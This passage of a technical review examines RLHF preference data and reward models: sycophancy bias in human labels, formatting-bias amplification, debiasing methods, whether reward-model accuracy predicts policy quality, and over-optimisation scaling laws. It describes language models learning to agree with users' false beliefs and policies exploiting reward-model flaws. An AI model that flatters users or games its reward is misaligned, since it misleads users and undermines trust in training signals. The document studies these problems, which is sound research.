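*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the early evidence. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF using 23 features, then measured how well each feature predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. An increase from 50% to 56% implies a gap of 0.24, a little over half the gap in the example.

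"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a helpful correction 45% of the time. Best-of-N sampling with this reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning increased two.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three datasets of human labels, using a judge model to rate how much each response agreed with the user. The Community Alignment dataset has annotators from five countries.

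| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Both agree equally | Chosen response agrees less | Share agreeing more, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of the figures in the last column are close to the 60% in the example, but the responses in these pairs also differ in other ways. Many users are right, and a good response should agree with them. The clearest sign of bias comes from prompts in which users make an unjustified moral or interpersonal claim. On those prompts, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it lost slightly more often than it won.

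Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as with thumbs ratings. Someone who shares the mistake in a prompt is more likely to reward a response that repeats it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this idea, since users there judge answers to their own questions. However, the three datasets differ in many other ways, and no one has tested the idea directly.

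Judge models can introduce the same bias through their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that avoid correcting users' factual errors. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, policies trained on such criteria wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for policies trained on the opposite criteria. After 10 steps, the difference was 0.3 points. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause sycophancy, but randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

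### From a few hundred pairs to a biased policy

Formatting is easier to count than flattery, so researchers can trace a formatting bias from the data to the policy more closely. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all pairs containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added a few pairs in which both responses had the same text, but only the chosen one used a list or bold text. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs that differed only in format.

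| Biased pairs added | Prefers lists | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The last row represents at most about 500 added pairs. So few pairs can have such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicts them.

Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train one policy with offline DPO on all 60,000 prompts at once and another in three rounds of 20,000, with the second policy writing new responses each round. After one round, the second policy was about as biased as the first, although it had seen a third as many prompts. Later rounds made it clearly more biased, and PPO also amplified the bias more than offline DPO did. The frequent policy updates that saved labels in the DeepMind experiment can therefore also make a policy exploit a biased reward sooner.

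Reward models also amplify biases that occur naturally. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. When only one response used a list or similar structure, that response was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time and compared reward models' choices with those of three annotators per pair. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

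Flattery was a partial exception. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, but general language models used as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human labellers with a judge model could therefore increase sycophancy.

### Removing a bias from the data

The simplest remedy is to delete pairs that contain the unwanted feature. When Zhang and colleagues did this for lists and bold text, the reward model's preference for both almost disappeared, but they lost 57% of their data, and accuracy on the hard chat questions in the original RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. They did not delete a random 57% for comparison, so the drop may come from having less data or from losing good responses that used formatting.

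A filter would waste less data if it kept pairs in which both responses use lists or are similar in length. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, rewards that both responses receive for the same feature cancel out, so these pairs have little effect on the reward for that feature. Any preference for it left over from earlier training can therefore remain. Even when the reward model was trained on data without formatted pairs, DPO increased the use of bold text and lists in a policy that already used heavy formatting.

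Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied the missing evidence with counterfactual pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and left the chosen response unchanged. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering their RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure.

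Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the original models did not favour these two features more than people did. The design makes this likely because the feature always appears in the rejected response. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one response uses a list, and the list wins 655 of them. Adding 310 counterfactual pairs would make lists win half the time. Adding 1,000 would make them win only 33% of the time, and the reward model would learn to penalise lists. A more neutral design would add the list to the chosen response in half the counterfactual pairs and to the rejected response in the other half, so that only quality predicts the label.

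Correcting some biases can leave others in place or make them worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after another team retrained it on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Their own method keeps all the data and trains the reward model to output two scores, one for quality and one for format. The two scores are trained to predict the labels together, while a penalty keeps the quality score from tracking the number of lists or bold words. The resulting model preferred bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53%, and its accuracy on hard chat questions was 72.8%. The method needs a feature that a program can count, which makes it harder to apply to flattery bias.

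A dataset meant to reduce sycophancy also has to distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, because a model that learned to disagree with everyone would be no better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance of labels separately for valid and invalid claims and reweighting the data where needed, but they did not train a model on reweighted data. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting the smallest penalty that keeps agreement with false beliefs from increasing. In the 60% example, this penalty is 0.41. They have not tested the method, which requires a reliable detector of agreement. If the detector misses subtle agreement, such as presenting only the evidence for the user's view, training may shift the policy towards that kind of agreement.

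## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better fine-tuned model?

Better labels raise a reward model's accuracy, as Skywork's curation did, but many of the experiments so far did not test whether a policy trained against that model also improves. Malik and colleagues tested this when they built RewardBench 2. Scores on their benchmark predicted best-of-N results well but were a poor guide to reinforcement learning results, except for identifying very bad reward models.

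### A benchmark with new prompts

Older benchmarks often took their prompts from the tests that researchers later use to grade policies, so a correlation between scores on the two could come from shared questions. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased messages from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked all the prompts for overlap with 20 common policy benchmarks.

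RewardBench 2 uses a different method in each domain to determine which responses are correct. Two language models had to agree on whether a response was factually accurate, a program checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and the team verified every mathematics item by hand. For precise instructions, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so a reward model can't earn the point just by favouring the model that writes better. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

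In the best-of-N test, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one response per prompt. Tülu 3 had not yet had its preference training. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice mattered little.

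### Seventeen runs of reinforcement learning

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 policy with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. A version trained with DPO on Tülu 3's preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, trained on Tülu prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
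| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on a Tülu model, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Across all 17 reward models, the published RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's result, but this depends on three deliberately bad reward models. Without them, the correlation is −0.72, although RewardBench 2 still has a correlation of 0.65 with best-of-16 for the remaining 14.

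The correlation is negative because of the five reward models in the last two rows, which score well on the benchmark but produce worse policies. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points and the policies by only 1.2, with no clear trend, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy does harm.

With the same Tülu labels and training settings, replacing the reward model's Tülu base with Llama 3.1 Instruct raised its benchmark score from about 60 to 69.5 but lowered the policy's average from about 60 to 56.4. Both bases started as Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The prompts matter as well. Adding Tülu's data to Skywork's, with the base and settings unchanged, raised the policy's average from 58.5 to 60.4.

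Malik and colleagues don't explain why a mismatch does so much damage. They found that reward models rank text from their own base family slightly higher than other reward models do, but did not test whether this causes the gap. All 17 runs trained the same policy, and each result is the best checkpoint from several settings, which hides any later decline. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

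Other studies also found that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well the policy trained on it will perform. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the performance of the policies they trained. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 also correlated negatively with the policy's improvement, whereas accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set was a much better predictor. *R-Align* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of two judge models with similar scores on three benchmarks. Training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed.

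More accurate reward models generally did produce better policies in *ResponseRank* (2025), which trained them for three simulated robots and a driving task, using 5,000 comparisons each. Each reward model was trained on the same task it was later used for, so the mismatches in Malik and colleagues' experiment did not arise.

### Why nearly equal rewards slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy could mislead even without a mismatch, because it doesn't measure the distances between scores, which reinforcement learning uses.

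The simplest version of the argument treats the policy as a list of adjustable numbers, one per response, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the number for response $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the policy's responses. A response gains probability only to the extent that its reward is above average. If all likely responses receive almost the same reward, every derivative is close to zero and the policy hardly moves.

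Suppose a policy writes three responses equally often, and two reward models rank them identically.

| | Worst | Middle | Best | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from reward model A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |
| Derivative under A | −0.0033 | 0 | 0.0033 | |
| Scores from reward model B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Derivative under B | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | |

Reward models A and B are both 100% accurate, and both would pick the same response in best-of-3 sampling. With plain gradient steps and no penalty for drift, a policy needs 100 times as many steps under A as under B to make the same progress.

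The penalty makes A even worse. Malik et al. and Razin et al. both used a $\beta$ of 0.05 in their experiments. At that value, the exact solution from the background section gives the best response a probability of only 40% under A, and the worst response 27%. Under B, the policy writes the best response almost every time.

Razin and colleagues prove a version for real language models. The time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, grows at least in proportion to

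$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3},$$

where the variance is taken over the starting policy's responses to each prompt. A's variance is 10,000 times smaller than B's, so its minimum time is about 22 times as long. For the simplified policy, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate one gives a single excellent response a high score and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, which is enough to make that response common.

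Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For example, a reward model that only separates fluent answers from garbled ones can do a lot to improve a weak policy. But it would give nearly equal scores to all the answers from a policy that always writes fluently, however good or bad they were in other ways.

### Less accurate reward models that trained better policies

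In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, using ArmoRM instead of people to provide the true reward. They trained five reward models on the same 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, varying only the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's original responses, and ArmoRM labelled all the pairs.

The sixth reward model is the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which keeps every ranking correct. The table shows accuracy on two kinds of response and the reward variance for the starting policy.

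| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% on-policy pairs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell.

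After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, the highest of the measures tested.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so the experiment doesn't establish which of the two helped. It does show that off-policy accuracy was misleading, because a benchmark made of UltraFeedback's responses would have ranked the reward model with no on-policy pairs first and the one with only on-policy pairs last.

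A second experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed across policies. High variance alone was not enough to produce a large gain. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy but was inaccurate, and training with it raised its own scores the most without a matching rise in true reward.

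### Why rescaling the rewards did not help

Multiplying A's scores by 100 would turn A into B, but no single multiplier can fix a reward model whose scores are too close together on half of the prompts, because it also spreads out the scores on the other half. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. The variances in the table therefore show how well a reward model separates responses to the same prompt, relative to the overall spread of its scores.

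In preliminary tests, multiplying the rewards further did not change the pattern. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the gaps are tiny, an update estimated from a few responses is mostly noise, which rescaling amplifies along with the signal. Another reason is probably that their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. This largely cancels a uniform multiplier, although the penalty for drift becomes relatively weaker. For the same reason, uniformly small scores probably slow training less in practice than the 100-fold slowdown in the example.

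Razin and colleagues propose training reward models to leave wider margins between responses, but they haven't tested this. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to the rewards and reports faster learning. Zero-mean noise raises the measured reward variance without separating good responses from bad ones, and in plain policy-gradient training it leaves the average update unchanged. Razin and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't explain the faster learning.

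### When more optimisation makes the policy worse

A reward model can fail through slow learning or through over-optimisation, in which the policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

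With $d$ as the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ (not the penalty coefficient) describes the later damage. Under best-of-N, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at a divergence of 4, or choosing among about 150 responses. If better data lowered $\beta$ to 0.2, the peak would move to about 1,400 responses, and the true reward there would be 25% higher.

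More preference data brought higher true rewards and less over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues did not find as simple a formula for the effect of data as for the effect of reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

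DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies the missing formula for data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. Each one then chose among up to 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts. The highest true reward that each could reach closely followed

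$$a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the flattening.

On the fitted curve, about half of the total gain comes from the first 10,000 comparisons, and doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 would increase the total by only about a tenth. The theory behind the formula also implies that the divergence allowed during optimisation should grow with $\log M$, so ten times as many labels justify choosing among roughly ten times as many responses.

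Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about labelling. First, the team added data in blocks of 300 pairs per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. New prompts may therefore account for much of the gain. Second, the team tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning, but did not train a policy.

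### Labelling what the policy writes now

Razin and colleagues' table supports labelling the policy's own responses, but not labelling only those. Raising the share of on-policy pairs from none to half produced about three-quarters of the total improvement in both on-policy accuracy and reward variance, with almost no loss of accuracy on other responses. Raising it from half to all added little to either measure and lowered off-policy accuracy by nearly 13 points. Off-policy accuracy may matter later, when the policy has changed and writes responses unlike its first ones.

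Because the policy keeps changing, the labels have to keep up with it. If a developer collects fresh labels and retrains the reward model in $k$ equal stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional true reward of

$$\beta\, d \log k .$$

Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so the first refresh adds more than any later one. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

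*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated retraining in a simulated setting and found the same broad pattern, with over-optimisation decreasing each round and gains shrinking. Restarting each round from the original policy was safe but limited how far the policy could improve. Other ways of starting a round often failed to undo damage from an early one. DeepMind's online method updated the reward model much more often, after every 64 labels.

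Some newer methods adapt the reward model without collecting new labels at every step. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model. This method responds to a case in which the policy exploited one flaw in a fixed reward model until training collapsed. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model on the responses the policy generates during training.

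Finally, a preference dataset can be tested directly by training a policy on it, as *C2* (2026) does. Two judge models each built 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback prompts with eight candidate responses per prompt, and DPO then trained the same starting policy on each set. Pairs from the judge that uses written rubrics raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 6 points more than the other judge's pairs for a Tülu 3 policy, but by only 2.7 points more for Qwen3. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen3's less varied responses, which give a better judge less to choose from. The judges' benchmark scores could not have shown this difference, because they would be the same for both policies.

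The test should also match the intended use, because Melikidze and colleagues found pairs that were excellent for DPO but poor for training a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, partly does this by checking its rankings against both best-of-N and PPO results.

Training a policy for every candidate dataset is expensive, so a developer could first screen the reward models trained on those datasets. Razin and colleagues' measurements needed only ten responses from the current policy to each of 500 prompts, scored by the reward model and by a trusted judge. Before any reinforcement learning, the developer can drop reward models that give those responses nearly equal scores or rank them wrongly. The developer can then train the same starting policy with each remaining reward model and save checkpoints during training. Scoring the checkpoints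 with a judge that supplied none of the labels can show where true quality peaks.
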